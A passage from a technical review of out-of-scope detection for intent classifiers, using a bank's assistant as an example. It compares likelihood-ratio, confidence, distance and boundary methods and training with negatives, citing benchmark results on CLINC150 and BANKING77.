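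A detector can fail badly if it doesn't average the log-probability over the length of the text. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, fine-tuned Llama 2 on posts from internet newsgroups and tried to detect sentences from film reviews by their raw probability. The AUROC was 0.8%, which means that in almost every pairing of a post with a review sentence, the model gave the sentence the higher probability. The posts were less probable because they were much longer.

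The same researchers recommend a likelihood ratio, which compares the model before and after fine-tuning:

ratio(x) = p_base(x) / p_tuned(x)

A request is more likely to be out of scope if the ratio of its probability before fine-tuning to its probability after is high. If fine-tuning makes a balance question 1,000 times more probable and a football question 10 times less probable, their ratios are 0.001 and 10. A rare word lowers both probabilities in the ratio, so much of its effect cancels out. On the newsgroup task, the ratio's AUROC was 100%.

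If the bank knew how probable each request was among unsupported requests and among supported ones, the best possible score would be the first probability divided by the second. Nobody knows the distribution of unsupported requests, so the ratio uses the base model, which was trained on a wide range of text, as a substitute. This works less well when the unsupported text isn't ordinary language. On text-message spam, which contains deliberate misspellings, the ratio had an AUROC of 87%, against 96% for raw probability. The bank should therefore test separately whether the ratio catches gibberish.

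### Distance scores

Distance scores compare a request's embedding, h(x), with the embeddings of the training requests. Mahalanobis distance, here in its squared form, measures how far the request is from the center of the nearest intent:

distance(x) = min over c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average embedding for intent c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much embeddings of the same intent vary in each direction and how variation in one direction relates to variation in another. Its inverse gives less weight to directions in which supported requests vary a lot. If the variance is 4 in one direction and 0.25 in another, and the two are uncorrelated, a difference of 1 adds 0.25 to the score in the first direction and 4 in the second.

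Nearest-neighbor distance uses individual training requests instead of averages:

distance(x) = ‖z(x) − z_k‖

Here z(x) is the request's embedding scaled to length 1, and z_k is the scaled embedding of its k-th closest training request. This score requires no assumption about the shape of each intent's cluster, but the bank has to store the training embeddings.

### Why confidence can miss a change in wording

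*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* explains mathematically why confidence and density scores respond to different things. Let s be a request's semantic features, which depend on the intent y, and b its background features, such as slang. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an intent given the request is proportional to three factors:

p(y | x) ∝ p(s | y) × p(b | y) × p(y)

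If the background features are independent of the intent, p(b | y) equals p(b), which is the same for every intent. It then cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1:

p(y | x) = p(s | y) p(y) / (the sum of p(s | y′) p(y′) over all intents y′)

The probability of the request itself still includes the background features:

p(x) = p(s) × p(b)

Suppose the three intents are equally common, and the content of a request has a probability of 0.6 under the balance intent and 0.1 under each of the other two. The probability that it is a balance question is 0.6 / 0.8, or 75%. If half of customers write in standard English and 1% write in slang, the slang version of the request is 50 times less probable than the standard version, but the probability that it is a balance question is still 75%. A density score will therefore flag the slang version, but a confidence score won't.

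This depends on slang being equally common for every intent. If customers reporting fraud use it three times as often as the others, the probability of the balance intent falls from 75% to 60%, so the wording does affect confidence. The derivation also assumes that wording and content vary independently within each intent. It describes the true probabilities, which a trained network only approximates, perhaps badly on text unlike its training data.

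### Fourteen pairs of datasets

The researchers tested the argument by fine-tuning RoBERTa for confidence scores and GPT-2, a language model of about the same size, for perplexity. Two of their 14 tests used unseen classes. One set news stories from the five most common categories against the rest, and the other split Wikipedia articles in a similar way. The remaining 12 kept the task the same but changed the source of the text. In one task, the classifier labels reviews as positive or negative, using film reviews from SST-2 and IMDB and business reviews from Yelp. In the second, it judges whether one sentence follows from another, using SNLI, MNLI and RTE.

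| Supported data | Other data | Perplexity AUROC | Confidence AUROC | Accuracy on other data (change) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, top 5 categories | Other categories | 60.2 | 78.9 | None possible |
| Wikipedia, 4 classes | Other classes | 75.4 | 88.8 | None possible |
| SST-2 | IMDB | 97.9 | 66.2 | 92.0 (−1.8) |
| SST-2 | Yelp | 98.7 | 57.5 | 94.4 (+0.6) |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 96.9 | 82.6 | 89.2 (−6.3) |
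| IMDB | Yelp | 77.9 | 67.1 | 95.4 (−0.1) |
| Yelp | SST-2 | 98.9 | 85.9 | 88.9 (−9.3) |
| Yelp | IMDB | 86.6 | 61.8 | 93.2 (−5.0) |
| SNLI | RTE | 94.6 | 78.7 | 67.5 (−22.6) |
| SNLI | MNLI | 96.7 | 75.6 | 77.9 (−12.2) |
| RTE | SNLI | 81.2 | 45.1 | 82.0 (+6.9) |
| RTE | MNLI | 81.4 | 55.5 | 77.3 (+2.2) |
| MNLI | SNLI | 75.7 | 56.1 | 80.4 (−4.4) |
| MNLI | RTE | 68.0 | 76.5 | 76.5 (−8.3) |

Confidence did better on both tests with unseen classes, and perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 changes of source. For deciding when to refuse, though, the accuracy column matters more than which score detected better. The classifier trained on SST-2 was slightly more accurate on Yelp reviews than on its own test data. Perplexity detected those reviews almost perfectly, so a system that used it to refuse would have rejected inputs that the classifier labels correctly 94% of the time. Confidence detected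 them at close to chance because the classifier was confident about them, and usually right.

Refusing is easier to defend when a classifier trained on SNLI receives RTE sentences, because its accuracy drops to 67.5%. Even then, refusing them all would lose about two correct answers for each wrong one it prevented. A high AUROC for detecting a new channel or customer group therefore isn't in itself a reason to refuse its requests. The bank should first check how often the classifier gets those requests right.

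The table also shows that the independence assumption is a fair approximation for some of these datasets but a poor one for others. If background features cancelled completely and nothing else changed, the confidence scores' AUROC would be near 50% for every change of source, but it ranges from 45.1% to 85.9%. Two of the highest figures are for SST-2 as the new source, where accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points, so the sentences probably gave the classifier less evidence of sentiment as well as having a different style. A larger RoBERTa also got a much higher score on IMDB against Yelp, and the researchers suggest that it had learned some background features. The bank can check the assumption on its own requests by training a simple model to predict intent from length, punctuation and channel alone. If that model does better than guessing, those features are not independent of intent.

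Perplexity works poorly on repetitive text. When the researchers added "and true is true" five times to MNLI sentences, the AUROC was 19.6%, because the language model could easily predict the repeated phrase. Perplexity would therefore be a poor way to detect requests in which a user pastes the same words over and over.

### Unsupported banking requests

News categories are much broader than banking intents, so the held-out intents that Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues used are a harder test of confidence scores. The researchers trained five pretrained models on supported requests only, with five or ten examples per intent, and repeated the training ten times for each combination of settings. For comparison, they also tested the models on CLINC150's general out-of-scope requests, which are the out-of-domain ones below. RoBERTa did best overall, with these results:

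| Supported intents | Examples per intent | In-domain: accuracy on supported | In-domain: recall | Out-of-domain: accuracy on supported | Out-of-domain: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking (10) | 5 | 83.8 | 78.4 | 83.8 | 97.0 |
| Banking (10) | 10 | 76.6 | 86.4 | 89.2 | 95.6 |
| Credit cards (10) | 5 | 64.5 | 86.8 | 81.2 | 96.7 |
| Credit cards (10) | 10 | 81.0 | 83.9 | 87.5 | 94.6 |
| BANKING77 (50) | 5 | 43.0 | 83.1 | 62.1 | 93.9 |
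| BANKING77 (50) | 10 | 59.7 | 79.1 | 70.3 | 94.0 |

Accuracy here counts a false refusal as an error. For each of the two kinds of unsupported request, the researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest sum of accuracy and recall on development data. A deployed assistant has to use the same threshold for both, because the kind of request isn't known in advance, so these results are somewhat optimistic.

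Accuracy and recall have to be read together. With ten examples per banking intent instead of five, in-domain recall rose from 78.4% to 86.4%, but accuracy fell by almost as much, so the sum of the two rose only from 162.2 to 163.0. The extra examples had mostly moved the threshold. They did help for credit cards and BANKING77, raising the sum by about 13 points in both.

Recall alone can reverse the comparison, making in-domain unsupported requests look easier to detect than out-of-domain ones. With five examples, a model called ELECTRA refused 89.4% of the in-domain unsupported requests and 87.3% of the out-of-domain ones. But the in-domain threshold also made it refuse or mislabel more supported requests, so its accuracy on them was 64.8%, compared with 75.5% at the out-of-domain threshold.

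The paper also reports a large gap in out-of-scope precision, which for RoBERTa with five banking examples was 78.6% in-domain and 92.9% out-of-domain. Most of this gap comes from the size of the test sets. Both figures imply that the classifier wrongly refused about 75 of the 500 supported requests, but it had only 350 in-domain requests to refuse, compared with 1,000 out-of-domain ones. With 1,000 in-domain requests to refuse and the same recall, precision would have been about 91%. The gap in recall doesn't depend on the size of the test sets, so it is better evidence that in-domain requests are harder to detect.

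Training on all the available examples didn't solve the problem. RoBERTa's confidence on unsupported banking requests was higher than with five examples, and it kept mistaking particular unsupported intents for particular supported ones. The researchers tested three confused pairs of intents by hiding the five words each pair had most in common, but most of the confusion remained. The water-bill question described earlier came from this test. In one credit card example, hiding "like", "credit" and "score" reduced a customer's request to improve their credit score to little more than "make my … better", and the classifier assigned it to changing a credit limit with 86% confidence.

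The test is limited because a sentence with several words hidden is itself an unusual input, and a classifier can be overconfident on unusual inputs for other reasons. Still, the result shows that removing the evidence for an intent doesn't reliably make the classifier unsure. A rule that refuses requests containing certain keywords would therefore fix only some of the mistakes.

### Distances before and after fine-tuning

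Distance scores depend on which encoder produces the embeddings. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) compared RoBERTa as released with three versions fine-tuned on the supported data in different ways. In one set of tests, the supported data were newsgroup posts and the unsupported data came from seven unrelated datasets, including CLINC150. In another, both came from different categories of the same news collection.

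| Unsupported data | Encoder | Mahalanobis AUROC | Nearest-neighbor AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven unrelated datasets | Pretrained only | 99.0–100 | 98.8–100 |
| Seven unrelated datasets | Fine-tuned (three versions) | 91.9–98.1 | 89.8–97.3 |
| Other news categories | Pretrained only | 55.0 | 81.6 |
| Other news categories | Fine-tuned (three versions) | 87.6–87.7 | 91.8–92.5 |

The pretrained encoder detected unrelated texts nearly perfectly, but was much worse than the fine-tuned encoders at detecting news stories from unsupported categories. It groups texts by subject and style, so newsgroup posts form one cluster, film reviews another, and all news stories a third. Fine-tuning splits the news cluster into one cluster per supported class. Stories from an unseen category then tend to fall between these clusters, where a distance score can detect them. But fine-tuning also moves unrelated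 texts into these gaps, closer to the supported data than before.

The change is gradual. On newsgroup posts against RTE, the Mahalanobis AUROC of one fine-tuned version fell from 95.5% after one pass through the training data to 91.9% after ten. Uppaal and colleagues therefore suggest stopping training early. They also tried training only the final layer and keeping the pretrained encoder fixed, but this gave at most 61% accuracy on the newsgroup classes, against 86% for full fine-tuning. The bank could instead keep two encoders, a fine-tuned one to classify requests and detect unsupported banking requests, and the original pretrained one to detect requests about other subjects. This would require an extra encoder run for each request.

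The untouched copy could also cause false refusals. In the same study, it separated IMDB reviews from SST-2 reviews with a Mahalanobis AUROC of 99.6%. Yet both datasets contain film reviews with the same two labels, and a classifier trained on IMDB correctly labels about 89% of SST-2 reviews. The score might flag slang and badly transcribed speech just as readily. Before using it, the bank should run its test set of supported but unfamiliar requests and count how many the score would reject.

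### Many narrow intents

The number and breadth of the supported intents also affect how well a score works. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues found that the likelihood ratio had an AUROC of 99% on two smaller collections of requests, but 92% on CLINC150, which has 150 intents. Mahalanobis distance, which uses the intent labels, reached 98% on CLINC150. A likely reason is that the 150 intents cover so many everyday subjects that together they resemble general conversation, so fine-tuning a language model on all of them barely changes the probabilities it assigns to requests. Mahalanobis distance instead measures how close a request is to each intent separately. A score that uses the labels is therefore worth trying for a bank that already has labeled requests.

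In other tests by the same researchers, the ratio did worse than chance on questions. With a model fine-tuned on mathematics, its AUROC was 21% on general questions from a reading-comprehension dataset. The researchers attribute such failures to the questions being short and uninformative. That can't be the full explanation, because CLINC150's requests are also short, and uninformative questions would give an AUROC near 50%. When the model wrote an answer and the ratio was computed on that answer given the question, the AUROC rose to 74%, but the same method gave 39% for a model fine-tuned on law. Anyone who adopts the ratio should at least check that it ranks a sample of their own requests in the right direction.

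Shaheen and Mendelson tested a more recent kind of detector that uses a language model's internal activity. A network called a sparse autoencoder breaks this activity down into a large set of features. Many of these features have a recognizable meaning, and only a few are active at once. The detector records the ten strongest features at each layer of Gemma 2. From supported texts, it learns how often each feature in one layer occurs together with each feature in the next. It gives a high suspicion score to requests that produce unusual combinations.

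This worked well on unrelated texts, separating newsgroup posts from four other datasets with an AUROC between 92% and 99%. On CLINC150, the AUROC fell to 74% with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 84% with the 9-billion-parameter one. Shaheen and Mendelson conclude that the features are coarser than the intents, so many different requests activate the same features, and that a larger model partly overcomes this.

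Their other results only partly support that explanation. The larger model did worse than the smaller one on three other near-OOD collections. The likelihood ratio, which doesn't use these features, also scored lowest on CLINC150 among the request datasets, at 85% to 87%. Coarse features may well contribute, but CLINC150 seems hard for methods that treat all supported requests as a single group.

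Some of the detector's mistakes were reasonable. When business news was the supported class and technology news was unsupported, the technology stories it rated least anomalous included "Intel Posts Higher Profit, Sales", which a careful scope statement for business news would probably cover.

### What the scores leave out

Li and colleagues argue that better versions of these scores won't solve the problem, because none of them measures whether an input comes from a different distribution. Low confidence means that no label scores clearly above the others, which also happens with supported inputs. When the researchers compared photographs showing objects from several supported classes with unsupported photographs, confidence-based scores separated the two with an AUROC of only about 60%. At the bank, a classifier with a strict threshold might refuse "I didn't make this transfer" for the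 same reason.

Distance scores fail when training did not require the encoder to learn the features that distinguish unsupported inputs from supported ones. In one experiment, a small network was trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, then given pictures of dogs. The dogs' embeddings overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 54%.

To find out how much information the embeddings contained, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on embeddings of both supported and unsupported images. Ordinary detectors aren't trained on unsupported images, so no distance score could avoid the errors this classifier still made. On near-OOD images, those errors lowered AUROC by more than 5 percentage points even for DINOv2, a very large image model. Irrelevant dimensions of the embedding caused further errors. Keeping only the most useful dimensions improved Mahalanobis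 distance by more than 10 points on average, but choosing them required examples of the unsupported images, and a choice that helped with one dataset made detection worse on others.

A more accurate density model doesn't necessarily help either. Suppose supported inputs are numbers centered on 0 and unsupported ones are centered on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A density model centered on 0 describes the supported data exactly, but it gives −2 and 2 the same score, and its AUROC is 85.5%. If the model's center is moved far to the left, it describes the data very badly, but it ranks larger numbers as more suspicious, which is the correct order, and the AUROC rises to 92.1%. Detection depends on how probable an input is among unsupported inputs compared with supported ones, and a density score estimates only the probability among supported inputs. The likelihood ratio uses a base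 model to estimate the other probability, so it works only as well as that model represents what users will ask.

The argument is strongest for unseen classes. Some of Li and colleagues' evidence concerns inputs from a different source, which a classifier may be right to accept. In their language example, a classifier trained on MNLI accepted more than 95% of SNLI examples at a threshold that accepted 95% of MNLI examples. They count this as a failure, but SNLI has the same three labels, and the classifier in the 14-pair study labeled 80% of SNLI examples correctly, so a refusal system would be right to accept most of them.

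A mistake in setting up a test can also make a score appear to fail, as Balachandran found in *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026). An audit of a document classifier had treated memos as unsupported, although the classifier's training data and the detector's reference data both included them. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 56%, and the detector under audit had one of 33% because it correctly rated the memos as familiar. After Balachandran removed memos from the data and retrained the classifier, the figures rose to 94% and 91%. The bank could make the same mistake if it withdrew its transfer service but left old transfer requests in the detector's reference data.

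Correcting the mistake didn't remove the gap that Li and colleagues describe. A classifier with labeled examples of both supported and unsupported data still beat the best ordinary detector in nearly every test. The gap was typically 2 to 10 points on near-OOD data and 29 points in the hardest case, posts about Mac hardware. It was 0.1 points when the supported images were everyday objects and animals and the unsupported ones were house numbers. Balachandran checked 24 standard pairs of image datasets and found no sign that researchers had made the mistake when building them, so the mistake doesn't explain why near-OOD images are hard in general.

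The scores fail on different inputs, so it makes sense to try adding them. Li and colleagues added a normalized Mahalanobis distance to a normalized confidence score. The sum beat both scores for some models on images of textures, but had no clear advantage on two other datasets. Adding the scores doesn't help when a request gets a confident label and an ordinary embedding, because both scores are then wrong. This could easily happen at the bank with the request to cancel a transfer.

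### Near-OOD images remain difficult

The newest image benchmark tests this case directly. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) looked for unsupported images among the 50,000 in ImageNet's validation set, which most researchers treat as supported. An earlier review had assigned none of the 1,000 classes to 2,597 of them. Annotators confirmed that 655 of these belonged to no class, found that 962 belonged to one, and couldn't settle the other 980. ImageNet labels one of the 655, an image of a small freshwater fish called a Denison barb, as an electric ray. Because all the images come from the same collection, a detector can make little use of differences in source.

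Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 detectors on eight image classifiers. At a threshold that accepted 95% of supported images, the best combination of detector and classifier accepted 64% of unsupported ones. When they included models that match images to text, every combination still accepted at least 51%. For one leading classifier, the error rate was 3.8 times as high in this study as on NINCO, an earlier near-OOD benchmark.

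These rates are for unusually hard cases, since every image in the set had already fooled the people who built ImageNet. A bank's classifier might accept half of the unsupported banking requests that the bank's own staff would have trouble labeling, but it would probably accept a smaller share of all unsupported banking requests.

Variants of Mahalanobis distance were the best detectors for six of the eight classifiers, but they led the next-best detector by only 2 to 3 points in the cases the researchers describe. The choice of encoder can matter more. In *CORE*'s benchmarks, distance scores varied the most between the two main types of image network, while confidence scores were the most consistent. If the bank replaces its encoder, it should rerun all four test sets before relying on a distance score again, even if the new encoder classifies supported requests more accurately.

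## Training a classifier to reject unsupported requests in its own subject area

A score computed only from supported requests gives little evidence that a customer's request to cancel a transfer is unsupported, because the classifier labels the request confidently and the request lies close to supported transfer requests. The bank can supply more evidence by training on examples of requests that the system should refuse, known as negatives. The bank also has to decide which part of the system refuses them.

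### Three designs

The simplest design adds a class, often called "none", to the classifier's final layer. The bank labels its negatives "none" and trains the classifier on them together with the supported requests. In the earlier example, the request to cancel a transfer had raw scores of 1, 5 and 0, which gave transfer 98% of the probability. If the new class scores 6, it gets 73% of the probability and transfer drops to 27%, so the assistant refuses. The bank needs negatives that resemble what customers will send, and a single class has to cover all of them, from mortgage applications to requests to cancel transfers.

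Microsoft's *None intent*, a documentation page for a commercial assistant-building tool, describes a built-in class for unsupported requests. The tool also assigns a request to this class if the top intent's score falls below a threshold. It doesn't apply the threshold when evaluating a model on a test set, so a bank using the tool would have to measure the threshold's effect separately.

A second design puts a separate in-or-out classifier first and sends only the accepted requests on to the intent classifier. The first classifier also needs negatives, preferably about as many as there are supported examples. With 15,000 supported examples and 100 negatives, a classifier that accepts everything is 99.3% accurate on the training data. The errors of the two stages also add up. If the first accepts 95% of supported requests and the second labels 95% of those correctly, about 90% of supported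 requests get the right label.

The third design draws a boundary around the training examples of each intent and refuses any request that falls outside all the boundaries. In principle it needs only supported requests, but the width of the boundaries is hard to choose well without some unsupported requests to test them on.

### How BERT did in 2019

Larson and colleagues tested the first two designs on CLINC150, along with a plain confidence threshold. These are their results for BERT, which was the most accurate model on supported requests:

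| Design | Negatives | Accuracy on supported | Out-of-scope recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class | 100 | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| Extra class | 250 | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Confidence threshold | 100, only to choose the threshold | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| In-or-out classifier, 1,000 supported examples | 250 | 94.4% | 46.5% |
| In-or-out classifier, all supported examples | 250, plus 14,750 Wikipedia sentences | 96.0% | 40.4% |

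BERT labeled nearly all supported requests correctly but accepted between 41% and 60% of the unsupported ones. Rasa, an open-source toolkit, had the highest recall on unsupported requests of any system in the study, at 66.0% with 250 negatives, but its accuracy on supported requests was lower than BERT's, at 90.9%.

The extra class did worse than the threshold with 100 negatives but better with 250. The researchers attribute gains like this to a larger share of negatives in the training data, since most models also refused more when they had fewer supported examples. For BERT, the number of negatives seems to have mattered more than their share. Its recall was 40.9% with 100 negatives and half the supported examples, a ratio of one to 75. With 250 negatives and all the supported examples, the ratio was similar, at one to 60, but recall was 59.2%. A bank with few negatives should therefore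 collect more of them before it tries to rebalance its data.

The threshold was unreliable for some models. Rasa's recall fell from 31.2% to 1.0% with half the training data, and to zero when some intents had far fewer examples than others.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. In 2026, Löwe and Silcock tested a language-model classifier that used only written descriptions of the categories, and it refused 891 of the same 1,000 out-of-scope queries.

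### What a classifier learns from easy negatives

Wikipedia sentences are a free source of negative examples that avoids the expert checking good negatives need. Adding 14,750 of them to the training data for in-or-out classifiers lowered recall from 46.5% to 40.4% for BERT, and from 52.8% to 32.4% for a small network that used pretrained sentence embeddings. Recall rose for three simpler models that work from words or short sequences of words, in one case from 25.6% to 39.7%. These changes can't be attributed to the Wikipedia sentences alone, because the runs that included them also used 15,000 supported examples instead of 1,000.

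BERT's drop may have happened because 98% of the negatives were encyclopedia prose. A pretrained encoder can easily tell a sentence about the length of a river from "move 100 dollars to my savings", so the classifier can get nearly all its training examples right by accepting anything that reads like a request to an assistant. It would then tend to accept CLINC150's out-of-scope queries, which also read like requests to an assistant.

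A later experiment fits this explanation. In *D2U*, Yilmaz and Toraman (2022) trained a BERT in-or-out classifier on negatives drawn mostly from Wikipedia. Its AUROC on CLINC150 was 85.6%, while an ordinary intent classifier that had seen no negatives reached 95.3% using its highest class probability. On BANKING77, the in-or-out classifier did better, with 99.9% against 94.9%. But the unsupported requests in that test came from CLINC150, and Yilmaz and Toraman suggest that the difference in subject made the task trivial. The 99.9% score means that the classifier can refuse the football question, but the test contained almost nothing like a request to cancel a transfer.

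The same negatives were more useful in another design. Yilmaz and Toraman trained a single network to give supported requests their correct intent and, for negatives, to spread its probability evenly over all the intents. With three intents, the target for a negative is one third each. The training loss for a negative is the average of −log p over the intents, so a prediction of 98%, 1% and 1% has a loss of 3.08, and an even split has a loss of 1.10. At run time, the system refuses requests whose probabilities are close to even.

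The best version of this design had an AUROC of 97.7% on CLINC150, compared with 96.3% for the same measure of evenness without negatives. One likely reason the negatives did no harm is that the network also had to tell 150 intents apart, so it couldn't rely on style alone. A bank that has only easy negatives is probably safer using them in a network that also learns the intents than in a separate in-or-out classifier.

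### Mixing two intents to make harder negatives

A harder negative shares features with supported requests. Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training*, make such negatives without writing any text. They take the embeddings of two training requests with different intents, h₁ and h₂, and mix them:

h = θh₁ + (1 − θ)h₂

The weight θ is a random number between 0 and 1. If a transfer request has the embedding (4, 0) and a balance question has (0, 4), a weight of 0.5 gives (2, 2), halfway between them. A weight of 0.9 gives (3.6, 0.4), which is harder to tell apart from the transfer request because it is much closer to it. The researchers label every mixture "none" and train BERT with this extra class, so the finished classifier needs no threshold. Each training batch has about 100 supported requests, 400 mixtures and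 100 ordinary sentences from question-answering and review datasets.

In the CLINC150 tests of the method, 25%, 50% or 75% of the intents counted as supported. The unsupported test requests came from the remaining intents, which were absent from the classifier's training data, and from all 1,200 official out-of-scope queries. The table gives the F1 score on unsupported requests. The last row shows the score for refusing every request, calculated from the test set sizes.

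| Negatives in training | 25% supported | 50% supported | 75% supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentences only | 36.9 | 28.8 | 48.3 |
| Mixtures only | 87.8 | 85.0 | 80.4 |
| Both | 92.4 | 90.3 | 86.3 |
| None: refuse every request | 88.9 | 75.4 | 58 |

Mixtures helped far more than ordinary sentences, and using both worked best. The first column overstates how well the method works, because 80% of the test requests were unsupported and refusing every request would have scored 88.9. The last column is more informative, and the mixtures have a clear advantage there.

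Replacing the ordinary sentences with programming questions or BANKING77 requests changed overall accuracy by less than one point. BANKING77 was the worst choice when half or more of the intents were supported, perhaps because CLINC150 also has banking intents, so some of the "negatives" were supported requests.

The researchers' BANKING77 test is closer to the bank's problem because every unsupported request was for a held-out banking intent. With 75% of the intents supported, mixing had an F1 score of 60.7 on unsupported requests, compared with 23.9 for a threshold on the highest class probability and about 40 for refusing everything. On CLINC150, with the same share of intents supported, mixing scored 86.3. Mixing therefore helps with unsupported banking requests but leaves many errors.

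Every mixture lies on a straight line between two supported requests, so the mixtures can miss some unsupported ones. A request to cancel a transfer, for example, may lie just past the transfer requests on the side away from balance questions, where no mixture can fall. Some mixtures may also land inside a supported intent and train the classifier to refuse requests it should accept. Zhan and colleagues suspect this is why accuracy on BANKING77 dropped sharply when they raised the number of mixtures per batch to 5,000.

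### DROID's results

*DROID* (Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula with two pretrained encoders, a general sentence encoder and one trained further on unlabeled requests to assistants. Both encoders stay fixed while small networks shorten their outputs to 256 numbers each and join them into one embedding. DROID mixes supported requests in this joint space, and each pass through the training data uses about 500 mixtures and 500 questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. The classifier has an extra class, and the system also refuses any request whose highest probability is below 0.7.

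On BANKING77, DROID's F1 scores on unsupported requests were 96.6, 94.4 and 91.2 with 25%, 50% and 75% of the intents supported. These are much higher than Zhan and colleagues' scores, but the tests are different. DROID's test set includes the 1,200 official out-of-scope queries from CLINC150, very few of which are about banking, and the paper does not score them separately from the held-out banking requests. If DROID refused all 1,200 in the 75% test and refused no supported requests, it could have accepted about 317 of the 760 unsupported banking requests, or 42%, and still scored 91.2. The true share may be much lower, but it can't be calculated from the F1 score.

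It is also unclear whether the classifier saw the held-out intents in training. Zawbaa, Rashwan and colleagues (2024) describe an earlier version of the system in *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification*. They write that they used "unselected intents and synthetic outliers" as out-of-scope examples, and the unselected intents are the ones in the test. DROID's dataset table likewise lists 6,884 requests from unselected BANKING77 intents under training. Elsewhere the DROID paper describes those intents as held out, so the table may only be counting the leftover requests. If the classifier trained on them, the test measures how well it recognizes requests for services it has already learned to refuse.

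The mixtures don't seem to be the main reason for DROID's high scores. In an experiment that started from ten mixtures and ten SQuAD questions, F1 on unsupported requests was typically between 95 and 98 on CLINC150 and BANKING77, even with few negatives. The choice of encoder had a larger effect. In one BANKING77 comparison with 25% of the intents supported, replacing the specially trained encoder with a standard RoBERTa lowered F1 from 90.8 to 65.6 on supported requests and from 95.6 to 89.8 on unsupported ones.

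### Negatives made from real requests

Mixtures exist only as lists of numbers, so nobody can read them to check their labels. A bank can also write negatives by hand. For example, Microsoft's documentation suggests adding "I want to buy a book" to the "none" class of a flight-booking assistant, which might otherwise confuse it with a request to book a flight. This teaches the classifier not to rely on the word "book". But that sentence is about another subject, so the bank would also need negatives about its own services, such as "stop the payment I made to my sister".

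*Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) turns supported requests into out-of-scope training examples by changing the list of intents instead of the request. It fine-tunes a language model that takes a request and descriptions of three candidate intents as input. For each request in the fine-tuning set, one training example lists the three intents that a smaller classifier ranks highest, with the correct intent as the label. Another lists three wrong intents chosen at random, with the label "out of scope". For example, a question about a savings balance could appear with descriptions of transfers, fraud reports and card orders.

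The method uses only five requests per intent and needs no unsupported ones. But randomly chosen intents will often have little to do with the request, so many of these negatives are easy to reject. When the bank's assistant receives a request to cancel a transfer, the list of intents will probably include transfers and other similar services. Taking the incorrect intents from the smaller classifier's top guesses would give negatives closer to that case. Neither approach works for a classifier with a fixed set of classes, since it doesn't take a list of intents as input.

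### Boundaries with more than one center

Many boundary methods give each intent one center and one radius. This works well when an intent's requests are all similar, but "send 50 dollars to my brother" and "move my savings to checking" may form two separate groups within the transfer intent. A single center would fall between the groups, and a circle wide enough to include both would also accept any unsupported requests that lie between them.

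Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method*, give each intent two centers. Their method embeds the training requests with MiniLM, a small pretrained encoder that they don't train further, and divides each intent's requests into two clusters. It then calculates a radius for each cluster:

radius = μ + λσ

Here μ is the average distance from the cluster's requests to its center, σ is the standard deviation of those distances, and λ sets the width. The distance is a simplified Mahalanobis distance that weights each dimension by its variance but ignores correlations between dimensions. The method divides a new request's distance to each center by that cluster's radius and refuses the request if the smallest result is above 1.

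Suppose the distances in one transfer cluster average 10, with a standard deviation of 2, and λ is 1. The radius is then 12. A request at a distance of 9 scores 0.75 and gets through. One at 15 scores 1.25, and the system refuses it unless it falls inside another cluster. Accepted requests go to two more language models, which choose a domain and then an intent.

In the BANKING77 tests, the unsupported requests came from held-out banking intents. The table compares the method with DA-ADB, an earlier boundary method that scored best on unsupported requests among the alternatives.

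| Intents supported | Method | F1 on supported | F1 on unsupported | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | DA-ADB | 73.1 | 86.6 | 81.2% |
| 25% | Two centers per intent | 75.8 | 94.0 | 89.1% |
| 50% | DA-ADB | 82.5 | 79.9 | 81.5% |
| 50% | Two centers per intent | 74.9 | 88.2 | 79.0% |
| 75% | DA-ADB | 85.9 | 69.4 | 81.1% |
| 75% | Two centers per intent | 70.3 | 86.5 | 77.8% |

The new method was better at refusing in all three tests, but its overall accuracy was lower in two of them because it labeled supported requests less accurately. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the models that choose the intent and suggest replacing them. Their figures support this explanation. In the 75% test, about a quarter of the requests were unsupported, so an F1 score of 86.5 means that false refusals and wrong acceptances totaled at most about 8% of the test set. The total error was 22%, so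 at least 14% of the requests must have been supported ones that passed the boundary check and then got the wrong label. A bank could keep the boundary check and use a better intent classifier after it.

There is less evidence that the second center itself helps. Xu and colleagues tried other models and removed the boundary check, but they don't report a run with one center per intent and everything else unchanged. They also used some unsupported requests to choose λ, so the method still needs some negative examples.

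Their comparison also casts doubt on DROID's. Both papers report the same F1 scores for DA-ADB, 73.05 and 86.57, in the 25% test on BANKING77, although only DROID's test includes the 1,200 extra queries. At least one paper has probably compared its method with DA-ADB scores from a different test.

Boundaries work better if the requests for each intent form a tight group. Contrastive learning is meant to produce such groups by training the encoder to place requests with the same intent closer together and requests with different intents farther apart. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues tried it in their tests with few examples and found no promising improvement on unsupported requests, either in-domain or out-of-domain.

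### Lowering confidence with distance

Qian and colleagues' method for IBM's assistant platform uses an intent classifier, a distance score and any available negative examples. It lowers the classifier's confidence when a request is far from the training examples. Designers on the platform often have few labeled examples and no training in machine learning, so the method can also run without negative examples.

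The intent classifier learns only from supported requests. Separately, a sentence encoder embeds each supported example, and the system stores in an index a weighted combination of that embedding and the average embedding for the example's intent. If the designer has supplied negative examples, the system stores their embeddings in the same index.

When a request arrives, the classifier gives each intent a confidence. The system then finds the nearest stored example and measures the cosine distance, d, which is 0 for embeddings that point the same way and 1 for ones at right angles. If the nearest example is a negative, it adds a constant to d. Finally, it discounts every confidence by the same factor:

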